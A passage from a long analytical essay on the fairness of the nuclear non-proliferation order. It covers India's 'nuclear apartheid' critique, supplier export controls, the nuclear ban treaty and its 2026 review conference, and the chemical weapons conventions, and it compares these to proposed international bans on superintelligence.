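A sceptic may reply that governments sign arms treaties out of self-interest and that talk of fairness is only for show. In *Justice, Fairness and Negotiation*, Albin concedes much of this. The negotiators she interviewed mainly wanted things such as disarmament, clean air or access to markets, rather than justice. She also describes an older view, which she traces to Hobbes, that justice consists only in keeping agreements, whatever their terms. On this view, the non-nuclear-weapon states have no grounds to complain that the deal is unequal, because they accepted it.

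But on the same view, the five must also keep their side of the bargain. If they have neglected a duty they accepted in Article VI, they have been unjust even by Hobbes's undemanding standard. A state's motive for signing does not determine what others owe it, just as someone who takes a job purely for the money can still complain if they aren't paid.

Müller answers the sceptic with Kant, who expected self-interest to push states into a legal order that they would later accept as right. Müller adds that states must find the rules legitimate and see one another keeping them, or they will drift back to looking after themselves. He also doubts that interest and fairness are easy to separate, because a government's idea of its interests usually includes a view of its proper share. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a government can present almost any interest as a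 claim to a fair share.

The sceptic has a point about how much of the bargain is still unmet. A country that benefits mainly from its neighbours not having the bomb has had that benefit for decades, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states did about their own arsenals. In Müller's terms, the five may have failed to deliver one of the three returns without cancelling the other two. This supports a serious complaint that the bargain has been only partly kept, and it helps explain why countries that call the treaty unfair stay in it.

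A different objection is that disarmament was never a condition of other states' agreement to forgo nuclear weapons. Yeaw (2026), in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, described the duty to pursue negotiations as one for all parties, which fits that reading. If it is correct, the five nuclear-weapon states owe the others good faith in negotiations but do not owe them disarmament in return for forgoing the weapons. Whether it is correct depends on the wording of Article VI and on what governments traded for it in the 1960s.

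## The case that denying technology keeps weaker states down

Some critics would object to the NPT even if the five nuclear-weapon states had kept every promise in it, because they think the hierarchy itself is wrong. A few states own the most powerful weapon, and they and their allies also largely decide who may buy the reactors, machine tools and computers that could help make one. Critics call these controls technology denial and argue that they keep former colonies weak, whatever reasons the suppliers give.

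*The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay on the institutions built around the treaty, gives a harsh version of the argument. It argues that a state without nuclear weapons is easier to threaten or invade, so keeping the bomb from governments hostile to the West also keeps them open to Western pressure. It adds that non-proliferation has become a standing justification for war, as in Iraq in 2003. But it concedes that the resulting order has been fairly stable and peaceful, which is how Nye and Ford would defend it.

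### Nuclear apartheid

Indian diplomats compared the nuclear order to apartheid before the NPT existed. They were objecting to an American proposal about peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for large civil works, according to *NPT@50*, a study of government archives by the Indian defence institute IDSA. The United States did not want other countries to develop the devices and offered to supply the explosions commercially. India called this "atomic apartheid". But M.A. Husain, one of India's negotiators, admitted in an internal note of April 1968 that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives could not be defended scientifically. India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion.

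India objected more broadly to the treaty's division of states into two classes. Its foreign minister told the Parliament of India (1967) that a treaty should not be unequal or hold back peaceful nuclear science in developing countries. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) records the Indian delegate Trivedi's criticism of the American and Soviet draft in Geneva that September. He said the draft gave nuclear-armed states a tacit licence to build more weapons and imposed prohibitions only on states without them. Other delegates had urged him to be realistic about what the nuclear powers would accept. He replied that it was just as unrealistic to expect threatened countries to welcome a treaty that left them less secure. He also recalled that Britain and France had once warned that more countries would build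 the bomb unless those that had it stopped producing it. France went on to test its first bomb in 1960, and China followed in 1964.

The archives show that India had other motives too. Its government had decided against signing before the final draft was ready. Husain advised his colleagues to keep complaining about the growth of existing arsenals because this helped to justify the decision. He also wanted them to play down the threat from China, partly because stressing it might lead the great powers to offer India more protection. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) wrote that it was "safe to predict" that any improvement in the disarmament terms would not go far enough, and told the delegation to vote for it and then say that it was inadequate.

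IDSA concludes that India used idealistic language to cover its pursuit of national interests. That is a fair description of the tactics, but in this top-secret paper to the prime minister, her secretary, Haksar, also complained of discrimination. He wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone else, though it neither needed nor wanted them. The paper was partly a brief for public speeches, so it is imperfect evidence of private belief. Still, Indian officials probably thought the treaty both unjust and bad for India.

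The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui went further and, in his 1979 BBC Reith Lectures, urged Africans to renounce the NPT. According to the University of Johannesburg's *The Golden Jubilee of Pax Africana*, he thought a nuclear-armed Africa might shock the nuclear powers into disarming, and would restore an adulthood that imperialism had taken away. Mazrui (1998), in *The Political Culture of the Nuclear Club*, defined nuclear apartheid as a world in which states with nuclear weapons face no special pressure to disarm, while states without them are punished if they try to acquire them. He called the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT "nuclear Brahmins", after the highest Hindu caste. He also noted bitterly that South Africa had joined the NPT just as its bomb was in danger of passing into Black hands.

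Mazrui considered nuclear weapons evil and wanted them abolished. *Ali Mazrui's nuclear pragmatism* (2024) summarises his theory as the claim that universal disarmament requires a modest spread of the weapons to the Global South. A little evidence supports this. In book extracts published by Jadaliyya, Shampa Biswas, an international relations scholar and nuclear abolitionist, observes that Henry Kissinger and other American cold warriors began campaigning for a world without nuclear weapons largely because they feared that the bomb would reach terrorists or "rogue" states. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since Mazrui's lectures, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. They have responded mainly by tightening controls on everyone else.

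Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made the phrase famous a few months after the Indian tests of May 1998. For Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, the injustice was mainly about protection. He described a band of countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok that nuclear weapons kept safe, with East Asia and Australasia also covered by American or Chinese arsenals. Only Africa and southern Asia were left outside. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, by what reasoning would it fail in India? He would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. (He counted all of Latin America as protected by the United States, which is a stretch, since the region had relied on a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out.)

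The historian Shane Maddock's version of the apartheid comparison, quoted in Oxford Political Review's *Good Uranium, Bad Uranium* (2022), has three classes: the five nuclear-weapon states, the Cold War allies with access to their weapons, and the states that renounced the bomb. This fits the facts better than a simple division by race or wealth. The comparison is still strained because states, unlike South Africans classified under apartheid, chose to join the NPT and may leave with three months' notice. But a state that leaves or stays out can expect to lose nuclear trade, so the choice isn't entirely free.

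### A slogan for a national bomb

Biswas agrees that the nuclear order is deeply unequal, and told Jadaliyya that she wrote her book, *Nuclear Desire*, partly to expose this. But she also studies how India used the apartheid argument to seek nuclear status for itself. A government can speak for everyone the rules exclude and then use their grievance to get its own exception.

Critics in South Asia made a similar point at the time. A writer in the regional magazine Himal mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The tests also contradicted India's long-held doctrine that nuclear deterrence was abhorrent. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traced the decision to a new consensus among Indian leaders that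 the weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. Singh could answer that China had the bomb and had helped Pakistan to get one. That is a serious security argument, but it would apply equally to a state that had never been colonised.

### How suppliers say no

The NPT forbids only nuclear explosives, and suppliers impose most of the other restrictions. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The following year, seven exporting countries began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common rules, which listed goods that members would sell only under international inspection and promised restraint in selling enrichment plants. In 1992 they agreed that countries other than the five nuclear-weapon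 states could buy reactors and fuel only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. They also added controls on ordinary industrial goods that could help a weapons programme. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, while countries that only buy have no vote.

Weiss's *India and the NPT* recounts that the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed an Indian nuclear research institute in 1944, a year before the first American test. After Canada withdrew its help following 1974, Indian engineers kept building reactors based on the Canadian design, but progress was slow. India also had too little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at only about half their capacity. This is good evidence that denying technology can hurt civilian development as well as weapons work.

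South Korea's experience is evidence against this claim. It joined the NPT in 1975, accepted inspection, bought foreign reactors and learned to build its own. In 2009 it won a contract to build four in the United Arab Emirates. Supplier controls did not stop a poor country that gave up the bomb from developing a nuclear industry. India suffered from the controls because it stayed outside the inspection system, though the Indian government would say that no country should have to give up sovereignty to get electricity.

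Limits on enrichment are harder for suppliers to defend, because states inside the treaty also face pressure to do without it. Tannenwald counts at least eighteen countries, mostly rich and powerful, that already enrich uranium. When the IAEA approved an international fuel bank, which would sell reactor fuel to countries unable to get it elsewhere, Iran's ambassador called it nuclear apartheid. Argentina reopened an enrichment plant, and its president, Cristina Kirchner, said the country should never have renounced the right to enrich. The charge against the fuel bank was weak, since a country can buy from it without giving up that right. The worry was that suppliers would come to judge every buyer by whether it accepted this voluntary alternative to enrichment.

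The United States applies that standard less strictly to its allies. South Korea had long resented the US refusal to let it enrich uranium, and in November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to civil enrichment there.

### India and the Cray

The United States also restricted exports of computers. In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy a Cray X-MP, an American computer that was among the fastest in the world. It could help forecast the monsoon, on which Indian farming depends, but it could also help design bombs and missiles. The US government refused to license the model India had asked for and eventually licensed a less powerful one for weather forecasting, with conditions on its use. It did not approve a Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

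The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 to build a supercomputer in India. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991. Indians often tell this as a story of denial backfiring. The refusal clearly explains much of C-DAC's urgency and political support.

But being denied a Cray can't explain all of India's effort to build its own supercomputers. India's National Aerospace Laboratories had a parallel computer, Flosolver, running in 1986, while the Cray negotiations were still under way, and other state laboratories had their own projects. The PARAM 8000 got its speed by linking many small processors, an approach that engineers in several countries were trying as chips became cheaper. Its processors came from Inmos, a British firm, and later PARAM machines used American ones. India could do without a Cray because it could still buy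 processors abroad.

The case therefore gives little support to either side's favourite claim. The refusal did not keep India from supercomputing for long or prevent the nuclear tests of 1998. But the case also does not show that denial generally helps the country denied, because a ban on the processors, like today's controls on AI chips, would have been much harder to get around.

### Different rules for friends

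A supplier can defend almost any single refusal on grounds of safety, so the charge of selective enforcement rests on comparing cases, usually starting with Israel. Israel has not broken the NPT because it never joined, but this means that a state which did join faces inspections and penalties that a state with an actual arsenal avoids. Biswas told Jadaliyya that people rarely discuss Israel as a rogue state, although its ability to do nuclear damage far exceeds that of the countries that get the label. In the early 1980s, Mazrui chaired a United Nations committee on proliferation whose members had no doubt that Israel was a nuclear power. They softened their conclusion to avoid giving Israel's neighbours a justification for seeking the bomb, and he later felt that he had helped to legitimise a monopoly.

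India, long denied nuclear technology, won an exemption from the suppliers' rules in 2008 through its deal with the United States. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the suppliers that held out until India restated its promise not to test again. Defenders of the deal say it put 14 of India's 22 reactors under permanent inspection, which decades of denial had not achieved. But imported fuel for those 14 left more Indian uranium for the other eight, and for weapons. Biswas thinks the deal helped normalise India's nuclear status. China kept selling reactors to Pakistan, saying that a contract signed before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004 allowed this.

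In the AUKUS agreement of 2021, the United States and Britain promised to help Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, acquire nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Inspection agreements under the NPT let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, though no state has done so. China called the plan a proliferation risk, and Indonesia worried about the precedent. The three partners reply that the reactors will arrive sealed, that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and that it will agree on special arrangements with the IAEA.

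These are real safeguards, and the provision is open to every member. Brazil is developing its own nuclear submarine and wants a similar arrangement. But when Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors, many arms controllers suspected a pretext for enriching uranium to bomb grade. Australia's record gives better grounds for trust than Iran's, but a country without powerful allies may still doubt that a clean record would get it the same help.

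The attacks on Iran are the most serious case. In June 2025 Israel, which is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and then the United States, one of the treaty's five privileged nuclear-weapon states, bombed nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. They attacked Iran again in 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran and some other states stressed at the conference that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the inspected facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

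Many other states wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's own conduct. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli strikes, the IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Iran had also enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far beyond what power reactors need and close to weapons grade. So Iran was not being singled out merely for enriching uranium, which Japan and Germany also do.

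The finding is good evidence against the claim that Iran was innocent, but it does not justify the bombing. When a state breaks its safeguards duties, the IAEA's statute provides for a report to the UN Security Council. It gives individual members no right to attack, and the Council had not authorised these strikes. When Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA inspection in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and called on Israel to open its own facilities to inspectors. In 2025 the United States joined Israel in bombing Iran. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of much of the enriched uranium that had caused the alarm.

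### China's resolution on peaceful uses

In 2021 China took the complaint about technology denial to the UN General Assembly. Its resolution on peaceful uses of technology affirmed that states have a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and objected to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. It applied well beyond the nuclear field. Fewer than eighty of the UN's 193 members voted for it. More than fifty voted against, including the United States and most of its allies, and the rest abstained or did not vote. The Assembly adopted a second version in December 2022, again over Western opposition.

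Opponents feared that the text would weaken the supplier groups by treating ordinary export controls as suspect. They also doubted China's motives for sponsoring it, since China was facing American restrictions on advanced chips. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither answers the developing countries' complaint, because importers still have no formal say in what suppliers restrict. The vote shows that the complaint has wide support, but also that the Global South is far from united. China has made related proposals on AI.

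China is an odd champion of states denied technology, because it is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and runs its own export controls. It has also blocked India from joining the group, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

### Equality or admission to the club

India has itself become a supplier. It joined the export-control groups for missiles in 2016, for conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and for chemical and biological materials in 2018. India once denounced atomic apartheid, but it now helps decide what others may buy. Singh had already leaned this way in his essay. He called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons, but he titled his closing section "Join the club" and insisted there that being a nuclear-weapon state was a fact and not a status for others to grant.

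Equal treatment could mean that every state may have nuclear weapons or that none may, so an appeal to equality cannot by itself settle what should follow. It does not justify adding just one more nuclear state. India's tests left Nepal and Zambia as unprotected as before, with another nuclear power to worry about. A government that complains of hierarchy is more convincing if it would accept the same limits itself and keeps opposing the privilege after gaining it. India meets this standard only in part, because it still calls for a convention to abolish nuclear weapons but has made its own disarmament depend on everyone else's.

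A state can want the full technology and sincerely not want the bomb, although its neighbours have to trust it or inspect it closely. *India’s Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* examines the years from 1974 to 1983, when India had shown that it could make a bomb but did not build an arsenal. The paper presents this inaction as a challenge to the fatalistic belief that any country with the know-how would use it. Brazil and Argentina have since kept enrichment plants without building weapons.

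An equal right to build superintelligence would be a worse remedy than an equal right to build the bomb, because a system that nobody can control would also endanger the people of the country that builds it. But the argument that denying technology keeps weaker states down would still apply to the chips and ordinary models that a ban might also restrict.

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, disagreed with Mazrui's position long before Mazrui gave his lectures. Nkrumah opposed the bomb for everyone and hosted an assembly in 1962 on "A world without the bomb". The Conversation's *Lessons from two pan-African giants on how to achieve genuine nuclear disarmament* contrasts the two men and notes that the African National Congress took Nkrumah's position in 1994, the year it came to power in South Africa. The party, which had fought apartheid at home, shared Mazrui's anger at nuclear apartheid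 but did not want the weapon. African states later made their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Möser (2025), in *Africa’s disarmament experience holds lessons for a stalled nuclear debate*, finds them increasingly frustrated by slow progress and by their exclusion from global forums.

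## The case for one ban that binds everyone

Nkrumah wanted no country to have the bomb, and in 2017 most of the world's governments agreed on a treaty with that aim. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has no category of nuclear-weapon states. Its supporters see hierarchy as the basic fault of the NPT and want the same prohibition for everyone. They would not be satisfied if the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states disarmed at their own pace, because they believe no state has a right to the weapons in the meantime. They also reject Mazrui's remedy of letting weaker states arm themselves.

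The former UN official Thakur (2017) thought the NPT's moral authority was exhausted. Ritchie (2019), in *A hegemonic nuclear order*, described the existing arrangements as a system of control that serves the powerful, and the ban as a challenge to that system.

### From humanitarian conferences to a treaty

In 1996 campaigners drafted a model for the phased disarmament convention that the Non-Aligned Movement wants. The draft made no progress at the time, but *The Struggle for Abolition*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history of disarmament diplomacy, describes it as a rallying point for later efforts. Such a convention requires the nuclear powers to take part in negotiations. The promoters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) decided to prohibit the weapons first and leave the details of elimination until a nuclear-armed state was willing to discuss them.

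They also changed what the talks were about. Around 2010, a group of governments, the Red Cross and campaigners began asking what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. Norway held a conference on this in Oslo in 2013. Mexico and Austria each held another in 2014, and 158 states attended the Austrian one in Vienna. Experts concluded that no country or relief agency could cope. A country can have a view on fallout or famine without having nuclear weapons, so the subject gave small states a standing they lacked in talks about deterrence. Ritchie and Egeland (2018), in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, describe the effort as a social movement across borders that aimed to make nuclear weapons unacceptable as tools of statecraft.

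Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the push for negotiations at the UN, so it did not come only from the Global South. When a UN committee voted in October 2016 on whether to hold the negotiations, the United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed them, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Voting in favour did not oblige a country to take part, and North Korea voted in favour but then stayed away from the talks.

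A Costa Rican diplomat, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired the negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. Support has been weaker than the vote suggested. Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia voted yes but have not joined, and Argentina, which also voted yes, now opposes the treaty.

### What the treaty requires

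Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) forbids every party to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Parties also may not let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to do anything the treaty bans. The clauses on threats, stationing and encouragement go well beyond the NPT and are a large part of why America's allies object, since a NATO member could hardly join and keep relying on American warheads.

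A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and let an international authority verify that they are gone. Or it can join while still armed, take the weapons out of service immediately and submit a plan for destroying them within 60 days. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) says the deadline for destruction is up to ten years. The treaty does not name the authority that would verify disarmament. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons* reports that Mexico and New Zealand led a working group on this question. The question has not been urgent, because no nuclear-armed state has shown any interest in joining.

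The TPNW reverses the NPT's inequality on inspections. A state that gives up an arsenal must accept inspections thorough enough to show that it has no undeclared nuclear material. A state that never had an arsenal can keep its existing inspection arrangements, or conclude the IAEA's basic agreement if it has none. The difference is principled, because a former owner still knows how to build the bomb and could have hidden some material. But the treaty did not raise the standard for everyone else, although many arms controllers wanted it to.

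The treaty divides responsibility for the damage from past testing less fairly. Article 6 makes each party responsible for helping the victims who live there and for cleaning up its own contaminated land. Article 7 also requires any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons to help, but no such country has joined. The main duties therefore fall on places such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs. Other parties must help if they can, but most are not rich.

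### Membership and the first Review Conference

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) took effect in January 2021. It has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. In 2025, Kyrgyzstan and Ghana helped bring the number of states that have signed or joined to more than half of all states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). All 54 African states support the treaty in some form, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), published by a Norwegian aid group that favours the treaty. In Europe, 33 of 47 states oppose it, and only Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See have joined. Most of the opponents are under American nuclear protection.

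South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo presided over the parties' first Review Conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. His country built nuclear weapons under apartheid and then dismantled them. In allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), he says it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, even by accident. His argument answers Nye and Ford on their own terms, because it treats the existing arsenals as the main danger.

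Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the ban treaty's parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, a few months after the NPT's members had failed to agree on anything. Consensus is much easier among states that already agree on a ban. In the declaration, quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the parties rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join.

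The main practical result was a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations that offer help. The parties put off creating an international trust fund to pay for it. This delay matters for fairness because a fund would have spread the cost beyond the countries that suffered the tests. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear devices, had joined South Africa, Kazakhstan and Kiribati in pressing for action at the UN General Assembly that autumn, according to ICAN's *At the UN* (2026). But the Marshall Islands has still not decided whether to join the treaty.

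All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Forty-six countries attended as observers. On AI, the parties discussed only its use in nuclear command and early-warning systems, and they asked the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of those systems.

### Chemical and biological weapons

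The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) are the best evidence of what an equal ban can do, because nearly every state has joined them, including the great powers. Neither gives anyone a right to keep the weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles under the chemical convention, totalling some 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors confirmed that these countries destroyed them all. The United States finished last, in July 2023, more than a decade late.

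India was one of the eight. It had denied having chemical weapons, but it joined the convention at the start, declared about a thousand tonnes of mustard agent and destroyed it under inspection by 2009. This is some evidence that its complaint about the NPT was more than a pretext, since it accepted intrusive inspection and disarmament when the rule applied to everyone. But chemical weapons were much less useful than nuclear ones, and India tested nuclear bombs before it had finished destroying its chemical stockpile.

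The same is true of the great powers. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before a treaty banned them, and Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before negotiators finished the convention. Both governments doubted the military value of these weapons, and both kept their nuclear ones. Equal rules probably made it easier for everyone else to join once the biggest owners were ready to stop, rather than causing states to disarm.

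Equal rules did not prevent cheating. The Soviet Union was one of the biological convention's three official sponsors, and it secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history while a member. The convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have provided some. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. In 2018 a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former spy in England, months after inspectors had certified the destruction of Russia's declared stocks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

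The consequences were unequal too. Syria lost its vote in the chemical weapons organisation in 2021, while Russia lost only an election for a seat on its council. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention doesn't allow this. So these treaties gave every state the same rules but still allowed plenty of hypocrisy. Under these treaties, though, nobody could defend the conduct. Syria and Russia denied the attacks, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states publish their nuclear doctrines.

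The bans also did little to settle the quarrel over access to technology. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, partly with materials from Western companies, a group of exporting countries began coordinating controls on chemicals and equipment. The group, known as the Australia Group, still has about forty members, most of them rich. Both conventions promise trade and scientific exchange for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries argued that any country that had accepted the ban should be able to buy freely. Iran especially resented the controls because it had been the victim of Iraq's attacks.

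The exporters answered that both conventions also forbid members to help anyone make the weapons, and that they could hardly obey that rule without checking their customers. That is a fair point, but a treaty body in which importers also vote could do the same checking.

### A ban without the owners

The usual objection to the TPNW is that it restrains only countries that had already abstained. Almost all its parties had renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and the nine states that have them have not joined the treaty and are not bound by it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the number of warheads available for use at 9,745 at the start of 2026, up from a low of 9,272 in 2017, when the treaty was adopted. The ban did not cause the increase, but its failure to prevent it supports the objection.

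NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that opponents also call the treaty divisive and say it could undermine the NPT. So far there is little sign of that. The division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them existed before the treaty. No country has left the NPT for the ban treaty, whose preamble calls the NPT the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. The last attempts at consensus in the 2022 and 2026 NPT reviews broke down over Ukraine and Iran respectively. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* describes the ban as a good-faith effort by more than 130 states to meet their own disarmament duty under the NPT.

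Supporters reply that a ban can stigmatize nuclear weapons without the consent of the states that own them. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that the ban is legitimate because it targets the weapons rather than particular states. It also argues that the ban will make possession itself harder to justify, and cites the slave trade and colonialism as practices whose defenders eventually accepted a norm against them.

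The comparison with the slave trade is weaker than it looks because Britain, the strongest naval power of its day, used warships and treaties to suppress the trade after giving it up, and nobody has that kind of power over the nine nuclear-armed states. Colonialism is a better comparison because the norm against it came largely from the weaker side, and the main colonial powers only abstained when the UN condemned colonial rule in 1960. But colonised peoples could also make their countries very expensive to govern, and Kiribati has no similar leverage over the United States.

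The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer models, and Considine places the TPNW in that tradition. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, yet legal trade in the mines almost disappeared, and the treaty influenced even the United States, which hardly used them for many years. But after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided they needed landmines again and left the treaty. If frightened governments will give up a norm against landmines, they will probably be at least as ready to ignore one against the weapon they consider their last defence.

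Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, told reporters that the 2026 conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France widened its compensation law that same week. The timing suggests a link, but victims in both countries had campaigned for years, and neither step reduces a nuclear arsenal. Both governments answer to voters and a free press. Stigma works mainly through such pressure, so a ban that binds every country equally may put more pressure on Britain than on North Korea. Researchers have used surveys to test whether the stigma of a ban sways voters at all.

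The ban may have more effect on countries that could come to want nuclear weapons or want to host another country's. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Their Abolition"), a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, connects the declaration's warnings to a debate in Japan about allowing American nuclear weapons into the country. A party to the TPNW could not allow this without breaking or leaving the treaty. But Japan has not joined, so the ban can influence it only if it cares what the treaty's members think.

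### One ban for superintelligence

The AI equivalent is the Statement on Superintelligence, a short text that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement names no country or company, and it makes no exception for democracies or for whoever is ahead.

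Those conditions would need a lot of work to be fair in practice. Scientists in the United States and China would dominate any consensus drawn from the people who build the most capable models. The statement also leaves open which public has to agree. A vote in Congress might count as buy-in for Americans, but people in Lagos or Dhaka would be exposed to the same system. Once the prohibition was lifted, the countries with the most chips would presumably build superintelligence first.

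A month earlier, on 22 September 2025, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed it at the launch. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and wanted to hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds. The call did not define the red lines, but its organisers suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and forbidding systems that copy themselves without control. It is therefore broader and vaguer than a ban on superintelligence, and a government could support it without wanting to stop anyone's research. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

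There is little evidence of support from the Global South. Besides Ressa, supporters of the red-lines call include Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a Turkish diplomat who once ran the chemical weapons inspectorate. Two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, joined the mostly Western names at the top of the Statement on Superintelligence. More than 100,000 people have signed it since, but that total does not show which countries they come from. All the signatories of both texts signed as individuals, and the organisers are based mainly in the United States and Europe.

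The governments of Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa helped lead the push for the nuclear ban treaty (TPNW), and dozens of poorer countries have since bound themselves to it. In AI, by contrast, the demand for an equal ban has come mostly from private citizens of countries that are ahead in the technology or allied to those that are. The demand can still be sincere, since a ban would first restrict American companies. But nobody can yet say that the states it is supposed to treat as equals have asked for it. The presidents of South Africa and Kazakhstan, which both belong to the TPNW, signed Finland's appeal in 2026, but that appeal stops well short of calling for a ban.

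The NPT exempted the five states that already had nuclear weapons, but a ban on superintelligence would need no such exemption because nobody has built it yet. The ban would first stop the few companies and governments able to try, while a country with no large data centres would give up only a distant option. There would be no arsenals to count or destroy, and no state would have to hand over a weapon it relies on for its survival. States have sometimes agreed to equal bans this early. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had fielded them, and the major powers later joined. But superintelligence would be harder to give up than those lasers because it could benefit its owner far more.

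Because no one has superintelligence yet, the objection about non-members is also more serious. The TPNW can go decades without a nuclear-armed member while deterrence, with luck, continues to hold. A ban on superintelligence that the United States or China ignored might fail completely the first time someone built it. Its supporters can't rely on stigma building slowly, as campaigners against nuclear weapons do. They would need the leading countries' agreement, or some way to stop them, from the beginning. Draft treaties try to secure this with limits on computing power. For now, several of the leading companies openly describe superintelligence as their goal, and their governments don't treat that as something to hide or excuse.

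## What Article VI requires and what the nuclear powers have done

The charge that the five nuclear-weapon states cheated everyone else depends largely on how people read Article VI, a single sentence of 48 words. If it is a promise to disarm, the five have not kept it in the 56 years since the treaty took effect. If it is only a promise to negotiate, they kept it for part of that time, and the dispute is about how honestly they negotiated and whether they have now stopped.

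### The wording

Article VI requires "each of the Parties" to negotiate in good faith, so Kenya has this duty as well as the United States. Besides the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament, the negotiations are supposed to cover a treaty for general and complete disarmament, under which states would also give up most of their ordinary armed forces. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the arms race. Nuclear disarmament does not strictly need a treaty, because the negotiations on it need only cover "effective measures", which could include cuts a government makes on its own.

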